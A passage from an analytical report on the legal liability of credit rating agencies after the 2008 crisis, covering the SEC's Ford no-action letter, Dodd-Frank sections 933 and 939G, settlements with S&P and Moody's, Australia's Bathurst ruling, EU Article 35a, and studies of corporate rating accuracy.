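Section 939G had a weakness. It abolished the agencies' exemption, but Section 11 covers only experts who consent, so an agency could avoid liability by refusing consent. An auditor can't refuse and keep the job, because a company must include audited accounts in its registration statement. Regulation AB came close to creating the same pressure for ratings, since an asset-backed security that needed a rating also needed the agency's consent, but nothing did so for corporate bonds. Dodd-Frank also worked against such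 pressure, because Section 939A required regulators to remove ratings from their rules.

Even with full compliance, liability would not have covered the worst ratings of 2004–2007, because Section 11 applies only to registered sales and banks sold most CDOs privately to institutions.

### Whether the agencies would have given in

Coakley thought the agencies' threat had defeated a sound rule. She pointed out that people had predicted since the 1930s that Section 11 would stifle legitimate financing, and that investors had won no substantial recovery under it in its first 30 years. The SEC could have let the market set a price for the new liability, or registered new agencies that were willing to accept that liability. If it thought an exemption was unavoidable, it could have tried to adopt one through formal rulemaking. She saw no reason the agencies couldn't price the risk, since "calculating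 risk of loss is the business of the rating agencies".

The cost of liability looks affordable if lawsuits are independent. Suppose an agency rates 1,000 deals a year, each worth $500 million, and has a 0.1% chance of losing a suit on each one. If a lost suit costs 10% of the deal, or $50 million, the agency needs to collect an extra $50,000 per deal, which is 0.01% of the money the issuer raises. Over a year this brings in $50 million, enough to cover the one suit the agency loses on average.

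But agencies' mistakes tend to happen at the same time, as they did in 2007. Suppose instead that all the risk comes from a slump with a 1% chance of happening each year, in which the agency loses suits on 100 of the 1,000 deals. The average is still one lost suit a year, but in the year of the slump the agency owes $5 billion. That is a hundred years of the extra fees and more than five times what Moody's earned from structured finance in 2006. Insurers would also hesitate to cover the agency, because so many claims would come at once.

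This is the best argument for the agencies. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, made a version of it about a House proposal to hold agencies liable for gross negligence, which Congress replaced with the fraud standard in Section 933. An auditor's error usually affects one company's accounts, but a faulty rating model can inflate hundreds of ratings. In *Ratings Reform*, Coffee (2011) concluded that a negligence standard could bankrupt the agencies or drive them out of rating risky structured debt. The agencies could never have repaid more than a small part of investors' losses, so he thought the law should deter careless ratings and cap damages. In the earlier illustration, damages of $500 million were enough to make honesty more profitable, so a cap needn't remove the deterrent.

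Fitch's objection that nobody can verify a prediction is weaker. A court can ask whether an agency checked its data and followed its own method without deciding whether the forecast was right. Section 11 would not have made an agency pay whenever an AAA bond defaulted. In its 2015 Omnicare decision, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion doesn't breach Section 11 merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the issuer leaves out important facts about its basis. Under that test, an agency would have had a good defence if it had disclosed a reasonable model, but might have had trouble if it had raised a rating well above its model's result without telling investors.

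Still, agencies had some reason to fear being judged in hindsight. If an agency rates 5,000 bonds that each have a 0.1% chance of default, about five will default even if the agency made no mistakes. In each case, it might have to persuade a judge or jury that the bond had looked almost perfectly safe when it was rated, and they might not believe it.

In July 2010, a few agencies halted public sales of asset-backed securities by refusing together, and the SEC's staff gave way almost immediately. The market was shut for only about a day, so the episode can't settle this argument. The refusal is also weak evidence of how long the agencies would have held out, because an agency willing to accept liability for a higher fee would still have refused on the first day to see whether it could avoid the liability altogether.

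Their continued refusal in November isn't much better evidence. By then the first letter had allowed deals to go ahead without consent, so agencies could refuse without losing fees. In a longer freeze they would have lost business, and a smaller agency might have consented in order to win it. Or issuers might have moved to private sales, where investors can't sue under Section 11.

Cross said the registered market had few issuers at the time. The SEC could therefore have let the freeze last longer with less harm than in 2006, though the agencies would also have lost less by waiting. Congress could have made the test more informative by delaying the repeal for a year, which would have given agencies, issuers and insurers time to negotiate. The agencies had threatened in December 2009 to withdraw, so legislators had seven months to plan.

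Nobody can tell from this episode whether expert liability would have made ratings more accurate, because the agencies never accepted it.

### The letter since 2010

The second Ford letter appears to still be in force in 2026. SIFMA, the main trade association for American securities firms, wrote in its comment letter *Concept Release on Residential Mortgage-Backed Securities Disclosures and Enhancements to Asset-Backed Securities* (2025) that Regulation AB still requires issuers to identify rating agencies, but that no issuer has done so since the repeal of Rule 436(g).

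The staff's original reason for the extension no longer applies. The SEC (2014) rewrote its rules for asset-backed securities and stopped using ratings to decide which issuers qualify for shelf registration, a faster way to sell bonds in batches. It adopted its main Dodd-Frank rules for rating agencies the same year, but it didn't withdraw the letter or remove the requirement that the letter suspends.

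In January 2022, ten organizations and individuals, including Frank Partnoy, signed Americans for Financial Reform's *Letter Calling on the SEC to Rescind the 2010 Ford Motor Credit No-Action Letter* (2022). They argued that the SEC's staff had contravened Section 939G and blocked an important route for investors to sue over inflated ratings. If the SEC rescinded the no-action letter, it would have to prepare for the agencies to refuse again to let issuers include their ratings in prospectuses. A long transition period or a cap on damages would make that less likely.

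SIFMA wants the SEC to revise or abolish requirements it considers outdated, including this one. Abolishing it would put asset-backed securities in the same position as corporate bonds. Section 939G would remain law, but it would matter only if an issuer chose to put a rating in its prospectus and the agency agreed to its inclusion.

The SEC hasn't committed to either course. In September 2025 it asked for comments on the loan data that issuers of mortgage securities must publish and on the definition of an asset-backed security (SEC, 2025). In January 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, announced a review of Regulation S-K, the broader set of disclosure rules that contains Regulation AB. The Structured Finance Association (2026), whose members include issuers, investors and rating agencies, replied that it did not intend to propose changes for now. It must reach consensus among its members before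 taking a position. In September 2026 the SEC's staff began letting issuers of asset-backed securities submit draft registration statements confidentially but did not change issuers' disclosure duties under Regulation AB, according to Mondaq's *ABS Market Update* (2026).

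## Lawsuits over AAA ratings

The agencies escaped expert liability for new ratings by refusing consent, but investors and governments could still sue over old ones. Between 2015 and 2017, Standard and Poor's and Moody's paid about $2.5 billion to settle claims by the federal government, states and a public pension fund over ratings from the mortgage boom. These claims relied on laws older than Dodd-Frank. Most of the money came from cases over false promises the agencies had made about how they produced their ratings.

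### Ratings as opinions

For decades the agencies argued in court that ratings are opinions, like newspaper editorials, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects them. American courts often agreed, and in some cases they made plaintiffs prove "actual malice", a standard that the Supreme Court created in 1964 for public officials who sue newspapers. Plaintiffs must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, so proving carelessness is not enough. In 2007 a federal appeals court applied this standard to the software company Compuware, which had sued Moody's over a downgrade, even though Compuware had paid for the rating.

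Comparing rating agencies to newspapers never suited structured finance well, because banks paid for their ratings and redesigned pools of loans until enough of the debt qualified as AAA under the rating model. Newspapers don't charge the subjects of their editorials or let them adjust their conduct until the editorial is favourable.

The agencies also had a defence that didn't depend on the Constitution. Fraud usually requires a false statement of fact, and a forecast isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, courts therefore allowed investors to sue over a rating only if the agency did not "genuinely believe" it, so investors had to prove what the analysts were thinking.

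Investors must also show that they reasonably relied on the rating and that it contributed to their losses, according to *Economic Considerations in Litigation Against Credit Rating Agencies* (2012) by Brattle Group, a consultancy that works on such cases. Large banks and funds had their own analysts, so agencies could argue that these investors hadn't relied on the rating. Agencies could also argue that the housing slump caused the losses.

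Law Journal Newsletters' *Civil Liability of Rating Agencies* (2010) reports that by October 2010 investors had named the agencies in dozens of lawsuits over the subprime collapse, but the agencies had persuaded judges to dismiss most of them. Some investors argued that the agencies had helped to design mortgage securities and were therefore liable as underwriters or as people who controlled the issuer. Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Declines to Impose Securities Act Liability Against Rating Agencies* (2011) reports that a federal appeals court in New York rejected both arguments in May 2011 but left open the possibility of expert liability.

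### What section 933 changed

Section 933 of Dodd-Frank amended the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal law against fraud in securities trading. One part, now in § 78o–7 of the U.S. Code, applies the act's enforcement and penalty provisions to rating agencies' statements as they apply to those of auditors and securities analysts. It also denies ratings the protection that companies have had since 1995 for "forward-looking statements", which covers projections that come with meaningful warnings and those that a plaintiff can't prove the speaker knew to be false.

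The other part concerns the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. In an ordinary fraud suit for damages under the 1934 act, the complaint must state particular facts that support a "strong inference" that the defendant acted with the required state of mind, which usually means knowing that a statement was false or being reckless about it. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–4*, a complaint against a rating agency can instead state facts that support a strong inference that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to do one of two things:

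- reasonably investigate the rated security, with respect to the "factual elements relied upon by its own methodology"
- get reasonable verification of those facts from competent sources independent of the issuer and the underwriter, which can mean checking a sample rather than doing a full audit

In fraud suits under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, judges pause discovery, the stage when plaintiffs can demand internal documents, while they decide whether to dismiss the case. Investors therefore have to write their complaint without the agency's emails. They will usually find it easier to show that an agency never checked the loans than that its analysts privately disbelieved the rating.

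Section 933 would have suited lawsuits over many mortgage securities from 2004–2007, because the agencies generally accepted the bank's loan file without comparing it with the lender's paperwork. It would have been much less useful against their other mistakes. An agency has to assume some chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and it can't verify that assumption by sampling loans. An agency that checked every loan but assumed far too low a correlation would have met both requirements. So would an agency that raised the AAA share by 12 points to please a bank, if its facts were right.

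The section changes only what investors must allege about the agency's state of mind. They still have to identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and later prove that the misleading statements caused their loss.

### Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and CalPERS

The most important early ruling against the agencies came before Dodd-Frank, in a suit that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank filed in 2008 against Morgan Stanley, Moody's and Standard and Poor's. The suit was over notes from Cheyne, a structured investment vehicle that borrowed by selling notes and invested the money in longer-term debt, including a lot of mortgage securities. The agencies gave Cheyne's senior notes their highest ratings, and Cheyne collapsed in 2007.

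In September 2009, Judge Shira Scheindlin of the federal court in Manhattan refused to dismiss the fraud claim under New York law. She accepted that ratings were opinions, but the bank had alleged that the agencies knew or recklessly disregarded facts that undermined the ratings. She also rejected the First Amendment defence, because the agencies had given these ratings to a select group of investors rather than the public. Banks sold most CDOs privately too, so Section 11 did not cover them, but by her reasoning the private sales also weakened the agencies' claim to be speaking to the public. The parties settled in April 2013, before trial and on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the agencies believed their ratings.

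In 2009 CalPERS, the California pension fund, sued the three large agencies for negligent misrepresentation over $1.3 billion of notes it had bought in 2006 from three vehicles, including Cheyne. Under California law, that claim requires proof that the agencies had no reasonable grounds for believing what they said, but it doesn't require proof of dishonesty. The agencies argued that free speech protected the ratings, but in 2014 a state appeals court let the case proceed. Because the agencies claimed special expertise and had information that investors couldn't see, a court could treat their ratings as statements of fact rather than opinion.

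Standard and Poor's paid CalPERS $125 million in February 2015, according to JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' articles. Moody's paid $130 million in 2016, after CalPERS had dropped Fitch from the case. These payments are decent evidence that the agencies feared a trial on whether their ratings had a reasonable basis. But CalPERS's claim was unusual because New York law, which many investors had to use, generally allows a suit over a careless statement only if the speaker and the listener have a relationship close to a contract.

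### United States v. Standard and Poor's

In February 2013, the Justice Department sued Standard and Poor's for $5 billion under the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA), which Congress passed after hundreds of savings and loan associations failed. FIRREA lets the government seek civil penalties for frauds that affect federally insured banks. Soon after the suit began, Jeffrey Manns pointed out in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* that nobody had used the law against a rating agency before.

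The old law gave the government ten years to sue, longer than investors had, so it could still reach conduct from 2004. Unlike an investor suing for fraud, the government didn't have to prove that any investor relied on a rating or lost money because of it, since mail and wire fraud don't require that. Because the case was civil, it needed to show only that fraud was more likely than not.

According to the law firm Orrick's *California Federal District Court Allows Government's FIRREA-Based RMBS Suit to Proceed* (2013), the Justice Department alleged that Standard and Poor's had misrepresented the credit risk of mortgage securities and CDOs. It also alleged that the company had falsely claimed that its relationships with investment banks didn't influence its ratings.

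The second allegation relied on a code of practices that Standard and Poor's first published in September 2004. Under the code, the fee "must not" influence whether the agency takes on an issuer or what rating it gives, and ratings "shall not be affected" by existing or potential business relationships. The agency's lawyer, John Keker, argued that such statements were puffery, vague boasting that the law doesn't expect anyone to take literally. He told the court that they were generic descriptions of the firm's aspirations and weren't material to the banks buying the securities, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *S&P Raises Puffery Defense Against U.S. Ratings Case*.

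The puffery defence was awkward for a firm that marketed itself as independent. If no reasonable investor believed that ratings were free from the influence of fees, it's hard to see why issuers would pay for them, except to satisfy regulations. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge OKs feds' $5B suit against Standard & Poor's* reported that Judge David Carter called the defence "deeply and unavoidably troubling". In a tentative ruling, he found the code too specific to be puffery because it was full of "shalls" and "must nots", according to Orrick. He refused to dismiss the case in July 2013.

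That ruling only allowed the case to go ahead. A month later, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2013) ended a suit in which Moody's own shareholders claimed that the company had lied about the independence of its ratings. The judge granted summary judgment because the evidence was too weak to justify a trial. The shareholders had to meet the requirements of the 1934 act, which were harder to meet than those the government faced under FIRREA.

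Standard and Poor's also claimed that the government was punishing it for downgrading the United States from AAA to AA+ in August 2011. Government officials had strongly objected to the downgrade (Constantine 2014, *Justice or Retribution*). If the claim had been true, it would have been a serious problem for liability, because a government that can punish an agency for fraud might also use that power to punish it for an unwelcome forecast. Standard and Poor's later acknowledged that the documents the government handed over didn't support the claim, and withdrew it. Moody's, which had kept its Aaa rating on the United States, also paid a large settlement two years later.

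### What Standard and Poor's admitted

The case ended in February 2015 without a trial. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, Standard and Poor's and its parent, McGraw Hill Financial, paid $1.375 billion. Half was a FIRREA penalty and the other half went to 19 states and the District of Columbia, which had mostly sued under their consumer protection laws. California received $210 million. The agreement left investors free to bring their own suits.

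McGraw Hill emphasized that the settlement contained no finding that it had broken the law, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *S&P to pay $1.37 billion to settle charges over crisis-era ratings* (2015). But the company agreed to a statement of facts, some of which concern CDO Evaluator, the model used to rate CDOs.

In 2004 the head of the global CDO group at Standard and Poor's helped direct an update of the model, partly to improve the results for some investment-grade CDOs by two or three notches and so increase market share. He and, by his account, another manager resisted changes proposed by a senior analyst because they thought the changes would lose the agency business. In July 2005, an investment bank told the agency that the new version would end its advantage over Moody's and Fitch on CDOs built from lower-rated assets. The managing director then reported that the agency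 had "toned down and slowed down" the release.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and State Partners Secure $1.375 Billion Settlement with S&P*, the agency also acknowledged that its staff knew in 2007 that many loans behind the securities they were rating were delinquent and that losses were probable. They continued to issue and confirm good ratings without adjusting them for the downgrades they expected.

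People at Standard and Poor's admitted that they weighed lost business when deciding how and when to change a model. That admission is better evidence of motive than the gap Griffin and Tang found between ratings and model results, but it doesn't show how much ratings rose because of this concern. Standard and Poor's never adopted the default assumptions that the head of its CDO group wanted to test with customers, and it kept working on the model update.

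Carrier Management (2015), an insurance trade publication, put the payment at about a year and a half of McGraw Hill's profit. The penalty was serious, but it came at least eight years after the ratings, by which time many of the managers responsible would have left or collected their bonuses.

### Moody's settlement of 2017

Moody's reached a similar agreement in January 2017 with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia. It paid about $864 million, including a federal penalty of $437.5 million, and acknowledged departing from its published standards. From 2001 it had used a more lenient standard for Aaa ratings on some structured securities without telling the general public. Moody's also promised to keep its sales staff separate from its analysts and to have its chief executive certify compliance.

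Griffin and Tang had found a similar discrepancy in the CDOs they studied. Using a looser standard wouldn't have been fraud if the agency had announced it, and investors could have decided whether to trust an Aaa CDO as much as an Aaa company.

The $864 million that Moody's paid was slightly less than the $881 million it earned from structured finance in 2006 alone. A manager who knew in 2004 that the firm would eventually pay this amount might still have decided the business was worth having. Fines deter agencies from inflating ratings only if they exceed the profits from doing so, and the agencies profited for several years.

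### Bathurst Regional Council

Standard and Poor's did worse in Australia, where the case went to judgment. In 2006 the Dutch bank ABN Amro created a security called a constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO), which Standard and Poor's rated AAA. The CPDO bet that large companies would not default. It borrowed to make bets of up to 15 times the money investors had put in, and if it lost money, it made larger bets to recover.

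When the bets total 15 times the investment, a 2% fall in their value costs investors 30% of their money. The rating therefore depended on how much the price of corporate default risk was likely to vary. Standard and Poor's did not calculate this itself but accepted ABN Amro's figure, which was much lower than the historical variation. Local councils in New South Wales bought about A$16 million of the notes and lost more than 90% of that money in 2008.

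In November 2012, Justice Jayne Jagot of the Federal Court of Australia ruled that no reasonably competent agency could have rated the notes AAA. She held Standard and Poor's, ABN Amro and the firm that sold the notes to the councils each liable for a third of the loss. An appeals court upheld the ruling against Standard and Poor's in 2014. De Bruyne (2015) wrote in *How the Threat of Holding Credit Rating Agencies Liable* that this was the first time a court had accepted that an agency could owe a duty of care to investors with whom it had no contract.

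The agency couldn't use the First Amendment in Australia, where the constitution protects only political communication. It argued that a duty of care to investors would expose it to unlimited claims from people it didn't know. But the agency knew that ABN Amro wanted the rating in order to sell these notes, and investors' total losses on the notes couldn't exceed the amount sold. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a rating of a large company, which thousands of people may consult for many purposes.

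### Wrong forecasts and false statements

| Case | Law it relied on | Main fault alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank | New York fraud law | Agencies didn't believe their ratings | Settled in 2013, terms private |
| CalPERS | California law on negligent misrepresentation | Ratings had no reasonable basis | $125 million from Standard and Poor's, $130 million from Moody's |
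| United States v. Standard and Poor's | FIRREA (1989) and state consumer laws | False promises of independence, ratings known to be wrong | $1.375 billion |
| Moody's settlement | FIRREA and state consumer laws | Undisclosed departure from published standards | $864 million |
| Bathurst | Australian law on negligence and misleading conduct | AAA rating that no competent agency would give | Agency liable for a third of the loss |

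None of these plaintiffs relied only on the default of an AAA bond. A default can't prove that an agency was dishonest, and in a slump it is weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that in a slump 28% of the CDOs rated by an honest but mistaken agency default, compared with 35% of those rated by a biased one. Someone who thought honesty and bias equally likely, and then saw one CDO default, should put the probability of bias at only 56%. Many defaults would be stronger evidence only if a court knew both default rates precisely.

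A statement about how an agency makes its ratings is easier to check than a rating itself. If an agency promises that business relationships won't affect its ratings, and its managers delay a new model because a bank complains, the promise was false whether or not any bond later defaulted. Emails and testimony can prove this, and the agency can't argue in defense that nobody foresaw the slump. This is largely why the government's cases succeeded where many investors' suits failed, although FIRREA's easier requirements also helped.

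An agency can reduce its risk of liability for false statements by promising less. If the 2004 code had said only that Standard and Poor's valued independence, the puffery defence might have worked. Dodd-Frank partly closed this gap by instructing the SEC to make every registered agency attach a statement to each rating. The statement must affirm that the rating was based solely on the merits of the security and that no other business activity influenced it, so an agency that lets fees affect a rating now has to make a false statement each time.

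But an honest agency with a bad model would make that statement truthfully. Most of the worst losses in mortgage CDOs came from mistakes about housing and correlation, which suits over false promises don't penalize. CalPERS and the Australian councils came closer to challenging those mistakes by arguing that the agencies hadn't taken reasonable care over the forecast itself, but they didn't ask a court to punish an agency merely for being wrong.

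### How much investors have used section 933

Investors seem to have made very little use of section 933, and no major recovery or judgment against a rating agency appears to have depended on it. The mortgage cases couldn't have relied on it because it took effect in July 2010, years after the ratings in dispute, and investors generally have to bring fraud suits under the 1934 act within five years of the violation.

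Few AAA securities issued since then have defaulted, so few investors have had large losses to recover. Those who have can often sue under state law instead, where they don't need section 933 because the 1934 act's strict rule on pleading the defendant's state of mind doesn't apply.

Carr (2018) was more optimistic about the section, listing it with the Abu Dhabi ruling among the developments that had made American courts less favourable to agencies. The ruling probably mattered more, because it gave investors a way to overcome the opinion defence before Congress acted.

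Section 933 may have worked even if few lawsuits followed, because fear of being sued could have led agencies to check loan data and issue fewer careless ratings. But AAA defaults and lawsuits could also have been rare because economic conditions were favorable, even if agencies had changed nothing.

### Article 35a in the European Union

In 2013, the European Union added Article 35a to its regulation on rating agencies. The article lets an investor claim damages if an agency, intentionally or with gross negligence, commits one of the infringements listed in the regulation and this affects a rating. These include failures to manage conflicts of interest and failures to use rigorous methods, so an agency can be liable for a careless forecast even if it made no false promise.

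The EU's liability rule is broader than section 933 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which covers only an agency's failure to check its facts. An investor must still show reasonable reliance on the rating and a loss caused by the infringement. In 2011 the European Commission proposed that, once an investor presented facts suggesting an infringement, the agency should have to prove it had not committed one. The final version dropped that, so investors have to present detailed evidence of what happened inside an agency, usually without access to its documents.

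Article 35a also lets issuers sue, unless they caused the infringement by supplying misleading information. Issuers are more likely to complain that a rating is too low than too high, so their suits could push agencies to give more generous ratings.

The regulation leaves terms such as "gross negligence" and "damage" to the national law that applies in each case. Two investors who lost money on the same bond through the same infringement could therefore get different results in different countries. Successful claims under Article 35a seem to be as rare as those under section 933.

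## Corporate bond ratings before and after Dodd-Frank

Investors have made little use of section 933, but the threat of a lawsuit or an SEC penalty could still have changed how agencies rate bonds. Economists have looked for a change mainly in the ratings of ordinary companies' bonds. The agencies rate thousands of these companies, which kept selling bonds after 2008 while the private market for new mortgage securities collapsed.

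The best-known study concluded that Dodd-Frank made corporate ratings less accurate. Studies that used more years or broader measures found that ratings were as accurate as before or more so. Either result is hard to attribute to the act, because it became law only a year after a severe recession ended.

### Why penalties could make ratings worse

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang tested two predictions about the act in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015). The "disciplining hypothesis" is that agencies facing bigger penalties will check their facts, improve their methods and supervise their analysts, making ratings more accurate. The "reputation hypothesis" is that agencies will protect themselves by rating companies lower than the evidence justifies, making ratings less accurate.

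The reputation hypothesis assumes that agencies are more likely to be penalized for ratings that are too high than for ratings that are too low. Investors may sue and the SEC may investigate if an agency gives an investment-grade rating to a company that soon defaults, but hardly anyone will sue over a junk rating for a company that survives.

Concern for reputation usually encourages experts to be honest, but "Political Correctness", a 2001 paper by the economist Stephen Morris, describes how it can make their advice useless. In his example, a policymaker asks a social scientist whether to adopt affirmative action. She thinks it is the wrong policy in this case, but she recommends it because she fears that opposing it would make her look racist. A colleague who favoured the policy would have given the same advice, so the policymaker learns nothing from hers.

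The same thing could happen to credit ratings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies have become weaker, which makes their bonds worth 1.5% less. If an agency downgrades exactly those 100, the prices of their bonds fall by 1.5%. If the agency fears lawsuits and also downgrades 50 sound companies, investors can't tell which companies are sound. They know that only two-thirds of the downgrades are deserved, so the price of each downgraded bond falls by only 1%.

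The reputation hypothesis predicts lower ratings, more false warnings and smaller price falls after downgrades. The disciplining hypothesis could also explain lower ratings, since the old ones may have been inflated, but it predicts that false warnings will not increase and that investors will take rating changes more seriously.

### Ratings from 2006 to 2012

Dimitrov and colleagues collected 26,625 new ratings, upgrades, downgrades and reaffirmations that the three large agencies announced between January 2006 and May 2012 for the bonds of American companies outside finance. They compared the 18,606 announcements up to 21 July 2010 with the 8,019 after it. They chose that date because section 933 and the SEC's wider powers to punish agencies took effect that day.

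The average rating rose after Dodd-Frank, from about BB+ to about BBB-, and false warnings fell from 44.8% of announcements to 39.2%. But companies had also become more profitable and less indebted by then. In regressions that controlled for each company's debt, earnings, size and share-price volatility, ratings tended to be lower after the act.

After Dodd-Frank, the odds of a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high as before, which would raise a 40% chance to about 44%. The odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high, which would raise a 40% chance to about 55%.

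They also measured how much prices fell when an agency announced a downgrade, reasoning that a bigger fall means investors learned more from it. For bonds, they compared the price on the last trading day before the announcement with the price on the first trading day after it. For shares, they took the price change over the three days around the announcement and subtracted the movement of the whole market.

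Finally, they split the sample by Fitch's market share in each industry. Becker and Milbourn had argued that Moody's and Standard and Poor's guard their reputations more carefully where Fitch is weak, so the reputation hypothesis predicts the largest effects in those industries. The disciplining hypothesis predicts the opposite, since ratings should have been more inflated where Fitch was strong.

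| After the act compared with before | All industries | Quarter with the lowest Fitch share | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative rating | 1.19 times higher | 2.27 times higher | No clear change |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times higher | 8.21 times higher | 1.35 times higher |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | From 1.023% to 0.654% | From 1.485% to 0.402% | From 0.869% to 0.904% |
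| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | From 2.461% to 1.248% | From 3.890% to 0.914% | From 2.138% to 1.472% |

All the changes in the low-Fitch column are statistically significant. Reactions to upgrades didn't clearly change in any group. Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that the reputation effect outweighed the disciplining effect, and warned that further raising the penalties for biased ratings could destroy information that investors use.

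### False warnings and missed defaults

The false-warning result is weaker than it looks because the researchers counted any rating of BB+ or lower as a false warning if the bond didn't default within a year, and very few junk bonds do. In Standard and Poor's long-run record, 0.89% of companies rated BB defaulted within a year, so about 99 in 100 accurate BB ratings would count as false warnings. Among companies rated B, 7.28% defaulted, so about 93 in 100 would.

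The number of false warnings rises whenever an agency moves bonds from investment grade to junk, even if it is right to do so. Suppose an agency has rated 1,000 companies BBB when they deserve BB. Correcting the ratings would prevent about 9 missed defaults in the next year and create about 991 false warnings.

The study couldn't detect the benefit of such a correction because no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of an investment-grade rating, before or after the act. Stricter ratings could add to the false warnings, but there were no missed defaults to prevent.

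Dimitrov and colleagues acknowledged that their definition was stringent and repeated the test with two others. The first allowed two years for a default, and the second also counted only bonds rated B+ or lower. The results didn't change. But at a default rate of 7.28% a year, about 86% of B-rated companies would still survive for two years, so these versions have much the same problem.

The false-warning result also adds little to the finding that ratings were lower. So few junk bonds default within a year that "rated junk" and "false warning" describe almost the same set of bonds. Yet the odds of a speculative rating rose by a factor of 1.19 and the odds of a false warning by a factor of 1.84. In industries where Fitch had a low market share, the factors were 2.27 and 8.21. Some of the gap may be real, since the smaller figures average the change over the whole rating scale and ratings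 may have fallen most around the junk line. But the two regressions also control for different things, which suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of model.

### The recession as an alternative explanation

The years before the act included the whole recession, and the years after it included only the recovery. Agencies try not to react to every swing in the economy, so ratings change more slowly than companies' finances. In a recovery, profits rise and share prices become less volatile before the agencies upgrade companies' ratings. Ratings then look too strict for the companies' current finances, even if the agencies' standards haven't changed.

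This lag could explain most of the 0.17-unit tightening in ratings that the regression attributes to Dodd-Frank. The company-specific part of daily share-price volatility fell from 2.35% before the act to 1.52% after it. In the regression, each percentage point of this volatility is associated with a rating 0.179 units lower. If the agencies had treated the calmer prices as temporary, ratings would have seemed to tighten by about 0.15 units.

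To address the recession objection, Dimitrov and colleagues added controls for GDP, the level and recent returns of the stock market, and analysts' profit forecasts, and got similar results. They also ran the same tests around the 2001 recession. Ratings became lower and false warnings more common after that recession too, but these changes were not concentrated in industries with a low Fitch share, and share prices reacted to downgrades much as before.

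The 2001 test supports the paper's case against Dodd-Frank less than the paper suggests. Lower ratings and more false warnings can follow a recession without Dodd-Frank, so these two results are weak evidence about the act. Public criticism may have made the agencies stricter both times, since they were also under attack in 2002 over Enron. The case against Dodd-Frank then depends on the comparison by Fitch's market share and on the price reactions.

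Fitch's market share may be a poor measure of how much the agencies cared about their reputations, since Bae, Kang and Wang found no relation between it and ratings after controlling for differences between industries. Fitch's share was also lowest in consumer durables in 2006 and in business equipment in 2012, and highest in utilities and telecoms. Demand for cars and computers swings with the economy much more than demand for electricity and phone service, so a deep recession followed by a recovery could have produced a similar pattern. The 2001 recession didn't produce one, but it was much milder.

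The decline in bond-price reactions was also less general than the averages suggest. The median fall after a downgrade barely changed, from 0.251% before the act to 0.246% after it. The average shrank because very large falls became fewer or smaller. Downgrades were also smaller, averaging 1.41 notches before the act and 1.17 after it. Per notch, the average bond-price fall shrank by about 23%, compared with 36% before adjusting for downgrade size. Share prices support the paper's argument better, since their median fall dropped from 0.98% to 0.38%.

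### Which parts of the act the study tested

The sample covers only the first 22 months after the act, when most of its rules for agencies didn't yet exist. The SEC didn't adopt the standard default tables and the main rules on internal controls until August 2014. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore tested the effect of easier lawsuits, SEC sanctions and the expectation of more rules. Their results can't show whether publishing comparable track records improved ratings.

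The authors tried to pin down the timing by moving the start of the "after" period. In industries with a low Fitch share, the estimated effect on ratings changed as follows:

| Start of the "after" period | Event | Extra effect on ratings (higher means stricter) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | First bill in the House | 0.34 (not significant) |
| December 2009 | Bills with the main provisions on agencies | 0.75 |
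| July 2010 | Act signed | 0.91 |
| May 2011 | SEC proposes detailed rules | 0.83 |

They argue that the effect grew as the law became more certain and then levelled off, which suggests that agencies were responding to the penalties rather than the detailed rules. That is plausible, but the economy was also recovering month by month, and ratings that lagged behind the recovery could have produced a similar pattern.

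The study excludes structured finance because the Federal Reserve's intervention and the collapse of the private mortgage market would have made it hard to attribute any change to the act. The study says its findings might not apply there, so it doesn't show whether Dodd-Frank improved structured finance ratings, the kind that had failed.

### A broader test of accuracy

deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, examined the same market and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He separated the boom from the crisis, comparing ratings from 2004 to June 2007 with those from July 2007 to June 2009 and from July 2009 to 2013. He also used all the ratings outstanding each year as well as new announcements. An agency that leaves a rating alone is still making a forecast, and counting only announcements would miss it.

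DeHaan mainly measured how well ratings ranked companies by risk. A ranking is very good if the lowest-rated 10% of bonds include 90% of those that later default, and worthless if they include only 10%. He found that the ranking was significantly better both during and after the crisis than before it.

This measure avoids the main flaw in counting false warnings. If an agency lowers every rating by one notch, every BBB- bond becomes junk and the number of false warnings jumps, but the order of the bonds stays the same. For the same reason, a ranking can't reveal inflated ratings.

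DeHaan therefore used other measures too:

| Measure | Change after the crisis, compared with 2004 to June 2007 |
|---|---|
| Missed defaults (share of defaulting bonds rated investment grade a year earlier) | Fell from 27.1% to zero |
| False warnings | Fell |
| Volatility of ratings | Fell |
| Downgrades of more than three notches | Fell |
| Warning time between the last junk rating and default | Rose |

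Some of these results were weaker when he added controls, and in one test false warnings rose during the crisis. But he found almost no evidence that ratings got worse. In four of six tests, he found lower ratings for companies with similar finances, so he broadly agrees with Dimitrov and colleagues that the agencies became stricter, but they disagree about whether this made ratings less accurate.

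The fall in missed defaults is impressive but may reflect only a few companies, because deHaan counted bonds and one large company can have dozens. Investment-grade bonds also rarely default. Dimitrov and colleagues found no missed defaults from 2006 on, so the ones deHaan found presumably involved ratings from 2004 and 2005.

DeHaan credits public criticism and pressure from regulators for the improvement. He doesn't show that Dodd-Frank caused it, and the timing suggests it wasn't the main cause, since ratings had already begun to rank companies better during the crisis, before Congress passed the act. His results make it hard to argue that the act damaged corporate ratings. They held when he moved the end of the crisis period to the day the president signed the act.

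### Why downgrades might move prices less

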